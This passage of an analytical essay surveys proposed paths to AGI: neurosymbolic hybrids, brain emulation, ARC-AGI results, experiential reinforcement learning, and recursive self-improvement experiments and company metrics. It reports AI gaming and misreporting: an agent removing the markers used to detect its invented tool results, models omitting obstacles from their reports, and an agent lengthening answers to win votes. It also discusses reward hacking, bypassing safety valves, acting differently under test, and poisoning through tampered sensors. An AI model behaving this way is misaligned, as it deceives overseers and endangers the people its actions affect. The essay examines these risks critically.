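Suppose a robot has to carry water and can see an unfamiliar mug. A neural network could add "this is probably a mug" to the graph. The logic engine could combine that with "mugs hold liquid" and conclude that the robot can use the object. If the robot spilled the water, the evolutionary program could try different grips. Goertzel hopes each part will help when another gets stuck. Hyperon also stores its own programs in the graph, where it can inspect and change them.

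Goertzel told The Millennium Project in 2023 that the necessary components "essentially already exist" and that human-level AGI might be only a few years away. He also said that his team was still optimising how the components worked together. Combining them is the hard part of any hybrid, because a wrong label from the neural network can lead to a chain of conclusions that follow logically but are false, and the number of possible deductions grows enormously as the graph gets larger.

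Dawid and LeCun also see a difficulty in combining logical rules with neural network training, which depends on calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. A logical rule either applies or does not, so a small change usually gives no signal about how to improve. LeCun therefore wants every module, including those that reason and plan, to allow this calculation. Neural and symbolic methods may still be compatible. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) combines JEPA-style prediction with symbolic methods, and *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* uses both learned and symbolic abstractions to plan long tasks.

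Domingos wants an even broader combination of symbolic logic, neural networks, evolution, statistics and reasoning by analogy, because each was designed for a different problem. But he told The Millennium Project that even a perfect combination would probably fall short of human level until some form of "self-organization emerges". Without an account of what this self-organization is or how to detect it, the claim is almost impossible to test.

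### Copying the brain

Researchers who copied the brain would not need to identify the missing component, since a good enough copy would include it. Dale Moore, an AI consultant to the US Department of Defense, told The Millennium Project that mimicking the brain was the path with the most potential. A full emulation would need a map of the neurons and their connections, plus a model of how each neuron behaves and changes as the brain learns. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion connections. Later that year a team that included the Allen Institute in Seattle used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with about nine million neurons, though this was a general model and not a copy of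 one animal's brain. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections, so a human emulation was still a long way off in 2026. Brain emulation looks the least likely of these proposals to produce AGI first.

### The puzzles that were supposed to show the gap

Chollet's view is the easiest to test because he built tests for it. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. As Fletcher and Khan summarise his argument, a developer can get a high score on a known task with enough data or specialised tuning, and the score is then weak evidence of how well the system generalises.

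François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 as a set of small puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every cell correct. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles. At least two people had solved each one within two attempts.

One type of puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 uses symbols. A strip at the top of the grid might contain a blue shape with one hole and a red shape with two, above several larger grey shapes that also have holes. The solver has to realise that the strip is a key and colour each grey shape according to its number of holes. Most people see this quickly. Language models seemed likely to fail because the colours have this meaning only within that puzzle, so a model cannot rely on memorised meanings. It has to form a hypothesis from two or three examples and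 check it against all of them.

For years, the results supported Chollet. Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC-AGI-2 then appeared to restore the gap. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025, but by July 2026 the best score was above 90%.

That rise refutes the strong claim that systems built around language models cannot infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Much of the improvement came from training models to reason at length and letting them try and reject several ideas. It did not require adding a separate logic engine of the kind Goertzel proposes, or a JEPA.

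Chollet's definition has held up better than the prediction many people drew from it. A person can solve these puzzles with almost no practice, but a developer can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so a score of 90% does not show how much preparation went into it. Solving the puzzles also does little to answer the other objections, because the puzzles contain no physics for a world model to learn, require no plans that last for days, and do not test counterfactual reasoning, such as working out what would have happened if a patient had not taken a drug.

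Chollet has responded to rising scores by making new tests. He has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a reasonable standard, but each new test has lasted less time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 little more than one. ARC-AGI-3 was beaten within six months, if one accepts Astra's score on the Provider Adapter harness.

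### What researchers believe

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. The report's panel surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" was likely to yield AGI. About 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The survey is good evidence that the scaling view was unpopular among academic researchers at the time, but weaker evidence about whether they were right. The respondents chose to take part, and the question left them to decide what counted as a current approach. Someone who treated long reasoning as a new approach could answer "unlikely" and still expect today's companies to succeed. The survey also came before almost all of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores.

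LeCun still argues that something new is needed, although the strength of his claims varies. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that language models are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports a milder view from June 2026, when he said that better language models could be one path but "it's kind of a slow way". His startup, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion to pursue his alternative, so he has a financial interest in being right.

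In October, Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, while most information in the real world is not, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). This claim fits the evidence much better than his 2023 statement with Dawid that machine-learning systems "cannot reason or plan". It would explain why Astra is so strong in mathematics, and it implies that progress in robotics will be slower.

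LeCun also compares the data available to a model and a child. In IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he estimates that the 20 to 30 trillion tokens of public text amount to about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes in total. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

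LeCun's comparison shows that text is not the only large source of data, but it does not establish his conclusion. Most of what a child sees is almost identical to what the child saw a second earlier, and LeCun himself argues that a good learner should discard most visual detail. Children born blind grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. His conclusion also has little bearing on the leading models if their developers train them on images and video as well.

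### Whether memory, tools and search are new components

Some of what critics called missing has been added to language models. In 2023 Dawid and LeCun objected that most systems use a fixed number of computational steps between input and output. Reasoning in writing, which is a form of search, removes that limit. Developers achieved it mainly by training existing networks differently.

Tool use is harder to classify. When a model writes a program and runs it to check an answer, a neural network is using a symbolic system. Marcus argued in 2025 that the success of such models vindicated the hybrid view. He has a point, since a code interpreter, unlike a neural network, follows explicit rules exactly. But the model still determines what program to write and what to do with the result, and it learned to do so through the usual training methods. Goertzel's design requires much closer cooperation,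 in which all the parts share the same knowledge.

Genewein and colleagues note that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come mostly from many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Such changes could eventually supply what the critics say is missing, without anyone agreeing on when they had produced a new method.

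Memory is the clearest example of an addition falling short. LeCun objects that language models have no lasting memory of their interactions. The memory features that raised Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 only partly address this, because the model's parameters stay fixed and it has to reread its notes each time. Today's products lack the ability to change their own parameters as they work while keeping what they already know.

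## The view that general ability will come from learning through sensors and the internet

Some researchers think a system would become generally intelligent mainly by gathering information from sensors, connected devices and the internet, acting on it, observing the result and changing itself.

Glenn describes an AGI that searches for information worldwide and learns through the Internet of Things, equipment that sends and receives data over the internet. It also phones people to interview them, makes logical deductions and rewrites its own code. He expects it to learn from experience without needing a massive database of its own. He thinks people might give it jobs such as managing a city's infrastructure and water supply.

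A water network is a good example because it has many sensors and because mistakes matter. Suppose pressure drops one night in a hilly district.

| Step | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Observe | It reads the pressure and flow sensors and finds the drop. |
| Search | It looks up the age of the pipes and telephones a crew that worked there last week. |
| Predict | It estimates that opening a half-closed valve would restore the pressure within ten minutes. |
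| Act | It opens the valve by remote control. |
| Compare | After ten minutes the pressure has recovered only halfway, so the prediction was wrong. |
| Update | It changes itself so that it will suspect a leak sooner next time. |

Agents that browse the web, run code and check the output already do versions of the first five steps. The sixth is much harder, and this view of AGI depends on it.

### The case for experience

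The best-known modern argument comes from David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data can make a system competent at what people already know, but does not contain new theorems and technologies. Experience, in their view, does not run out in the same way, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one would not, which improves its data.

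The main example given for this view is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form that software can check. It first learned from about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more using the checker. It later became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years, act directly on their surroundings and reason in ways that need not imitate people. They also want "grounded" rewards, which come from measured consequences. If an engineer rates plans for the water network before anyone tries them, only plans that look good to the engineer are rewarded. A reward based on measured leakage could favour a plan that no engineer would have thought of.

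They also imagine an agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago. It might have thought about physics in Newton's terms, and getting beyond Newton took experiments. This is a good argument that new science needs new data from the world, but a weaker argument that the AI itself has to keep learning. A fixed model could propose an experiment, people could run it, and a company could train its next model on the result, although this would be slower.

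### Rewards now and rewards later

Silver and Sutton's method is reinforcement learning, which needs some way to weigh a gain today against a loss next month. The usual measure is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose each step is a day. Raising the pressure in the hilly district earns 2 points today because complaints stop, but an old pipe bursts ten days later, which loses 5 points. If γ is 0.9, the burst counts for 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or 1.74 points. The return is +0.26, so raising the pressure looks worthwhile. If γ is 0.99, the burst counts for 4.52 points and the return is −2.52. The developer's choice of γ can therefore determine whether the system raises the pressure and bursts the pipe, even if it predicts the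 burst perfectly.

### What AlphaZero had that a city lacks

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned from the rules alone, starting from a network with random parameters.

For any position, the network estimates the probability of each move and the likely result. Before moving, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and the program has not yet explored much. This search normally finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the real result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). Because the search relies on the network, these adjustments also improve later searches.

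In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. It then lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Almost none of the conditions that let AlphaZero learn chess hold for a water network. A computer can play many chess games at once, and losing them does no harm. A city has only one network, so gathering a day of experience takes a day, and a bad experiment can flood a street. AlphaZero receives the full board position, while sensors cover only some of the pipes and a leak can go unnoticed for months. A chess game also has an undisputed result, but people disagree about how to balance safety, low cost and reliability in a water supply.

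Silver and Sutton accept that earlier reinforcement learning did not extend from closed problems to open-ended ones. They think it can now, because language models provide breadth and the world provides many measurable signals, such as cost, energy use and exam results. AlphaProof is only weak evidence for this, since a proof checker's output is as unambiguous as the result of a chess game.

AlphaZero's learning method worked for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game.

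The experts in The Millennium Project's study disagreed about this method. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought that learning from rewards was the likely path to AGI, probably combined with other kinds of learning. He pointed to MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that works out a game's rules by playing it, and suggested that its next step was to work out what matters in the physical world. LeCun said developers should abandon reinforcement learning as a path to autonomous AI and have systems learn world models by observation. The two sides partly agree, since Silver and Sutton also want agents to build world models and correct them through experience.

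An AI may not need physical surroundings to learn from experience. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that such learning needs only outside feedback that separates good states from bad ones and a way to move towards the good ones. An agent that writes a program and runs its tests has both. This makes learning through the internet look easier than learning through sensors, at least where a computer can check the work.

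Elsewhere on the internet, success is as hard to score as it is in a city. *Echo* (2026) points out that an agent in the open world cannot automatically tell whether its action achieved what the user wanted, and proposes learning from users' refinements. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), the agent learns without rewards by trying its own actions and training on the situations that follow. This can teach it what its actions do, but somebody still has to decide which results are desirable.

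### Looking up, remembering and changing

People use "learning" for three things an AI system can do. It can look something up, as when the water system reads a pump's manual. It can store a note in memory, such as that valve 14 sticks in cold weather. Or training can change the model's parameters, so that it predicts pressure better without reading anything. Most deployed models do only the first two.

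AI agents can achieve a good deal with memory. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) compares 13 agents that had spent 30 hours on a virtual island, recording what they tried in files, with 13 otherwise identical newcomers. In a test, eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents also placed an average of 10.3 objects on a spire, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower. The samples are small, but only the files could have carried the learning.

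A long memory is useful only if the system can find the relevant experience in it. *Synergy* (2026) describes an agent that scores each stored experience for usefulness. When the agent reuses an experience, the score rises or falls according to how much it helped, and changes less when the evidence is uncertain. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a similar way for robots to adapt. A robot's model takes in a record of its recent attempts and rewards, and its success rate improves while its parameters stay fixed, including on some tasks it had not seen before.

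Silver and Sutton count this kind of adaptation as learning from experience. It is also practical, because an engineer can read a note about valve 14 and delete it if it is wrong. But some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to write down.

Changing the parameters avoids this limit and the need to reread notes, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same parameters for many abilities, so an adjustment that improves one can ruin another. This is the main obstacle in continual learning, which *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines as the study of how agents can learn from a stream of changing data instead of a fixed dataset.

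If the water system trains each night on that day's readings, by the end of a dry summer it may forecast demand from garden sprinklers very well but no longer recognise the signs of a frozen pipe. No one could have detected this loss from the summer data.

Developers can help a model retain old knowledge by mixing old examples into the new training data, or by penalising changes that take the model too far from an earlier version. The first method requires storing old data and training on it repeatedly. In the second, a penalty strong enough to protect old knowledge also slows new learning.

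### Robots that learn from their own work

The best evidence of models updating their parameters from real experience comes from robots. The leading systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Until recently, developers trained them mainly to copy people.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, added a cycle of practice. A robot attempts a task, people record whether it succeeded, and an expert may take over to correct a mistake. A second network learns from these attempts to estimate how much longer the robot needs to finish. If its estimate is 40 seconds before a two-second movement and 30 seconds after it, the movement left the robot eight seconds ahead of the first estimate. The researchers then train the robot's model on both good and bad actions, labelling those that were better than expected. When the robot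 goes back to work, it can generate the kind of action that was labelled better.

On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

The robots in that study specialised in one task at a time, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single model on the experience of 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. The only reward was 1 for success and 0 for anything else. The average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice. Each update used older data as well as new experience, which is one of the defences against forgetting. However, the robots practised the eight tasks over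 the same period, which is easier than learning them one after another without forgetting any.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) goes further, using up to 96 robots and no new expert demonstrations once practice begins. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of recordings from shortly before the attempt ended and searches for similar moments in the fleet's successful attempts. It then trains more heavily on what the successful robots did next. With 96 robots, the success rate for packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, making failures about twelve times rarer. Across five tasks, the success rate was between 93.3% and 99.2% on robots that had supplied none of the training data.

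People still labelled every attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene afterwards. The 96-robot fleet had a fault about every 22 minutes, although faults took up only 1.3% of robot time.

Two other experiments tested ways to reduce the need for human scoring or real practice. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies hand-made rewards and inefficient exploration as the main bottlenecks, and has the robot's own model estimate how much progress it is making. Success on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a learned world model provides the feedback, and a real robot's average success rate on four tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. The robot always succeeded at one of these tasks, but succeeded less than half the time at another that involved pushing a T-shaped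 block.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning from deployed robots has recently become practical at scale. The experiments support this for short physical tasks with a clear end. They do not support Glenn's hope of learning without a massive database, because Amin and colleagues trained their model on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations before their robots began to practise.

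It is also doubtful whether practice makes a system general. A robot that learns to package phones correctly 98% of the time has improved at that one job. For this route to lead to AGI, experience of one job should make the next unfamiliar job quicker to learn, and none of these success rates measures that. Silver and Sutton cite a hypothesis that pursuing even a simple goal in a complicated world may require a wide range of skills. Keeping a city supplied with water could require a system to forecast the weather, read regulations and negotiate with repair crews. But a system might also get most of the reward with a few narrow tricks, and developers would then have little reason to train it further.

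How quickly this route could lead to general ability depends on the kind of experience it needs. Silver and Sutton suggest that the physical world may slow progress, because even a drug designed with AI has to go through trials that take time. Large fleets of robots can partly offset this, since 96 robots can collect four days' worth of experience in an hour. But they cannot make a pipe corrode faster or shorten the wait to see whether a treatment has side effects after five years.

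### What can go wrong inside the loop

Anyone who can alter the surroundings a system learns from has some influence over it. An attacker who made the hill district's sensors read low could teach the water system to pump too hard there, and the system might keep doing so after engineers repaired the sensors. False web pages could have a similar effect. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launching it on Twitter, after users steered it into posting racist messages. Sharing what one machine learns with a whole fleet makes the problem worse, because bad data from one place can change how every machine behaves.

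A system with accurate data can still pursue a badly chosen reward. If the water system loses points for each complaint, it could score higher by making the complaints line harder to reach. If it earns points for chlorine readings in the right range, it could treat the water near the sensors and neglect the rest. Silver and Sutton propose letting people's feedback adjust the reward as problems appear, much as a manager changes a target when staff start to game it. They admit this does not guarantee alignment. Feedback works best when harm is quick and visible, but contaminated water can injure people long before anyone traces the cause.

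Systems that learn by trial and error must also make some errors. The anonymous respondent from the Russian Academy of Science told The Millennium Project that such systems may try new behaviour just to explore, which is unacceptable in uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical treatment. Exploration does little damage when a robot drops a phone, but a water system that tries a lower dose of chlorine could make thousands of people ill. Developers can forbid only the dangerous actions they have thought of.

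A system that keeps learning is no longer the one its developers tested. Glenn therefore wants continuous audits and suggests keeping a log of changes to the neural network, similar to a flight recorder. The log would help investigators find out when a fault began, but it would be much less useful for preventing one, because nobody can reliably tell from millions of altered parameters how the system will behave.

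Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in this adaptability. An agent that learns from experience could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour, or find a way around broken equipment. The second ability is less reassuring than they suggest, because a system rewarded for keeping pressure high might treat a safety valve that keeps releasing pressure as broken equipment and find a way around it.

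### Starting in a closed simulation

Gabriel Mukobi, then a doctoral student at Stanford, proposed to The Millennium Project that developers begin with experiments in a simulation that has no connection to physical systems or the internet. If the system appeared safe, they would let it out slowly, and real life would be "the very last step". Glenn similarly suggests using very complex simulations to test whether an AGI acts on the values its developers intended.

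Simulation is a sensible first stage. In a simulated city, the system can practise on a thousand burst pipes in an afternoon and make its worst mistakes without hurting anyone. Engineers could then connect it to the real city's sensors but not its controls, and compare its recommendations with their own decisions.

Testing in simulation is limited because a simulation contains only what its builders know or what a model has learned from past data. It may leave out an unrecorded pipe, a crew that ignores instructions or an attacker who tampers with a sensor. A system can also learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation, and a capable one might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently outside. A more fundamental problem is that developers who keep a system in a sealed simulation lose much of the main benefit claimed for learning from experience, which is that the system can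 learn things from the world that people do not know. Once they release the system and it resumes learning, their test results describe an earlier version.

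## The view that AI will become general by improving itself

Some researchers expect the decisive advances toward general AI to come from AI research, once AI does enough of that research itself. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and creating a better AI system, which then creates a better one still, and so on. He says that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that today's systems make it plausible because they can program, do mathematics and work coherently for a long time.

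### Good's argument and Drexler's correction

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

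Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first round of improvement follows from the premises. If people built the machine and it is better at design than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including the machine itself. Later rounds also require that the difficulty of designing a better machine not grow faster than the designers' ability. If it does, the gains could shrink each round. Gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, would never add up to more than 20.

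Good's argument also doesn't explain how narrow AI could become general. He assumes a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, so his argument covers only the step from AGI to superintelligence. To explain the step from narrow AI to AGI, someone has to show that a machine can become good enough at AI research to improve itself without first being good at everything else.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a laboratory as a whole can carry out Good's loop, without the single self-rewriting program that many people had imagined. AI research consists of tasks, and developers can automate those tasks as they automate others. Better tools then speed up the development of the next tools.

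The way developers build language models supports Drexler's view. Nobody knows how to make a model much more capable by editing its parameters directly. To produce a better successor, a model has to help with human researchers' work, such as writing training code, choosing data and running experiments, and somebody has to provide the chips for a large training run. The Millennium Project therefore emphasizes the wrong ability when it requires an AGI to edit its own code.

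Drexler also distinguishes taking part in research from guiding and monitoring it, which he thinks people could do from outside the loop without slowing the research. That is plausible only while people can still understand the research, and worries about losing control come partly from the fear that they will stop understanding it.

### Better code and designs

Self-improvement, in the sense relevant here, requires a lasting change. A chatbot does not improve itself in this sense when it corrects its own answer. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) points out that such revision leaves nothing behind for the next task and corrects little without some outside signal. According to *RecurSciBench* (2026), current systems can change their stored experience, the code and tools around the model, the model's parameters or, in one case, their own strategy for making improvements.

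The best-known system that changes its own code is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine, an earlier system proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible for real software, so Zhang and colleagues used testing instead.

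The experiment began with a simple coding agent built on a fixed language model. In each round, a program picked an agent from an archive and gave it records of tasks it had failed. The agent proposed and made a change to its own code, and the program tested the new version on a set of programming tasks. Versions that could still edit code went into the archive even if they scored worse than their parents, because a poor version might later lead to a good one.

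After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 20% for the original. It had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and it tried several solutions before choosing one. The improvements also helped when the researchers substituted other language models. Progress was slower when the researchers had the original agent make all the changes to its descendants, which is good evidence that the better agents were also better at improving agents.

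However, the language model that ran the agents never changed, and people wrote the procedure for choosing which agents to build on and testing the new versions. One agent also cheated when the researchers asked it to stop inventing the results of tools it had not used. It removed the markers they relied on to detect the invented results.

### Better training data

A model can also improve its successor by writing training data. In a method called STaR, developers keep only the written reasoning that led to correct answers. *MetaRSI / RSI2* describes other systems that judge their own answers or write edits that become training data. A model that judges its own answers may reward its mistakes.

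Genewein and colleagues think companies are plausibly already using AI systems that reason at length to make or select training data for the next generation of models. If so, part of the self-improvement loop is already running, although people still decide what to do with the data.

### Better chips and tools

The clearest example of AI improving the equipment behind AI is AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025. A person gives it a working program and a second program that scores any new version. Google's Gemini models generate changes, the second program tests them, and AlphaEvolve saves the best versions as starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it works on the program it is given rather than on its own code.

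AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, which was based on an algorithm from 1969. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also suggested a simplification to a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip.

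One result came especially close to self-improvement. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 1% saving equals about a day and a half of normal progress. Many such savings could add up if AlphaEvolve or its successors keep finding them.

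All of this work depended on automatic scoring, which is much harder to provide for the choice of a research direction.

### One turn of the loop in a laboratory

AI companies combine these kinds of improvement in ordinary research projects. For example, a company might want its next model to keep old skills when it learns new ones. The table divides such a project into the six phases of AI research that OpenAI uses to classify its agents' work, plus two for the final training run and release.

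| Step | What AI agents can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a direction | Summarise earlier results | **Choose the goal** |
| Design an approach | Propose ways to mix old examples into new training | Select the proposals worth testing |
| Build | Write the training code and assemble the data | Review important changes |
| Experiment | Start small training runs and repair failed ones | Set the computing budget |
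| Analyse | Compare scores and look for errors | **Judge whether the gain is real** |
| Communicate | Draft a report | Question it and decide what to do next |
| Train | Monitor the large run | **Approve the run and its cost** |
| Release | Start the next project using the new model | Decide whether to deploy it |

In the last step, the new model replaces the agents that helped to build it, which completes the loop. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people at OpenAI still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. Agents' contributions grew at every stage between January and August 2026, but they rarely did high-level planning.

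People can judge results only as well as their information allows. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. A manager who reads only the report may approve a training run based on an experiment that did not really work.

### RSI Arena: agents that train other models

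*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how much of this process AI agents could do without help. Ten leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, were each given the same Nvidia base model, a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to behave as an assistant. This one could not stop at the end of an answer.

The researchers gave each agent six days, 1,000 hours on a graphics chip and $300 for its own running costs, and told it to produce the strongest model it could. The agent chose the training data, wrote the code and decided which version to submit. The researchers then tested the ten resulting models on 20 benchmarks and asked people to compare pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them.

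Nvidia had already trained the same base model into an assistant, which gave the researchers a standard for comparison. On each benchmark, they measured an agent's progress as:

100 × (score of the agent's model − score of the base model) / (score of Nvidia's assistant − score of the base model)

For example, if the base model scored 40 and Nvidia's assistant scored 60, a model that scored 55 would have closed 75% of the gap. The model Astra trained closed a median of 76% of the gap across 12 benchmarks. All ten agents produced working assistants.

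People still preferred Nvidia's assistant, but only slightly. When the researchers adjusted for answer length and formatting, it was level with the model Astra had trained. The adjustment matters because the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Nvidia's assistant also ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the agents were probably not competing against its best performance.

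Extra computing time did not guarantee a better model. The agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 of its 1,000 chip-hours, and people rated its model above those of two agents that used almost their entire budgets. The agents used similar methods, mostly fine-tuning the model on public collections of instructions and answers. They spent much of their time dealing with memory errors and storage limits, and waiting for chips.

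In a second stage, each agent received the votes and conversations involving its model and had three more days to improve it. After the adjustment for style, eight of the ten narrowed the gap with Nvidia's assistant. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's model improved most, from 207 points behind to 35, which on the researchers' rating scale raised its expected share of votes against Nvidia's assistant from about 23% to 45%. The typical length of its answers also rose, from 61 tokens to 508. Answers of only a few sentences often become more helpful when they are lengthened, but the change shows how easily an agent could learn to please voters.

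Benchmark scores hardly changed in the second stage, and those changes had no clear relation to changes in human ratings. One model also became more likely to help with harmful requests. Its score on a test of harmful compliance rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agent's instructions had not mentioned safety.

RSI Arena is strong evidence that agents can do all of the later part of model training. It is much weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement, because none of the agents improved itself. They trained a much smaller model, with about 3 billion parameters active at a time, and that model did not train anything. The agents also started from a model that Nvidia had already pretrained, which is the most expensive part of building one, and aimed at a standard that human researchers had already reached. A closer test of recursive self-improvement would be to have each new model train the next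 one and check whether the gains continued.

### How companies measure their own progress

AI companies can observe the loop under more realistic conditions, but they also choose what to measure. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Merged code has been through a project's checks and become part of the project.

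This measure is a better guide to who types the code than to how fast research moves. Total output would be five times as large if Anthropic's engineers wrote as much as before and Claude's code was added to theirs, but it would be unchanged if Claude only replaced what they used to write. A person may also have decided exactly what Claude should write.

Anthropic's newer measure is meant to show who is responsible for the work. In September 2026, the company estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Huang and colleagues also cite the August figure, as about a quarter. Claude still works under human supervision at the level Anthropic calls "leads", so the estimate does not mean that Claude runs a quarter of the company's research on its own. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they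 may misjudge how much a person contributed, particularly when a researcher gave the crucial idea in a conversation that the records do not include. The rise is probably too large to be only a rating error, but the exact figure deserves little confidence.

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had succeeded. Help Net Security reports that the term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition leaves out one of the hardest parts of research, turning a vague question into a well-defined task. People also had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

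OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. As recently as June, agents had contributed less effort than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was consuming more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures show that OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, but not whether research has sped up or by how much, since an agent can spend a full workday on an experiment that fails.

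"Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today," OpenAI wrote in a post quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to fully autonomous RSI, according to Kumari in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for self-improvement

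OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has a separate category for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 edition, a model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", requires fully automated AI research. One sign of that would be developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace sustained for several months.

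In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High. On 17 November, the company released two new models along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. Astra was the first High model that OpenAI had released outside the company, which leaves open whether it had used one internally before.

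OpenAI used five tests, which it divides into two stages.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
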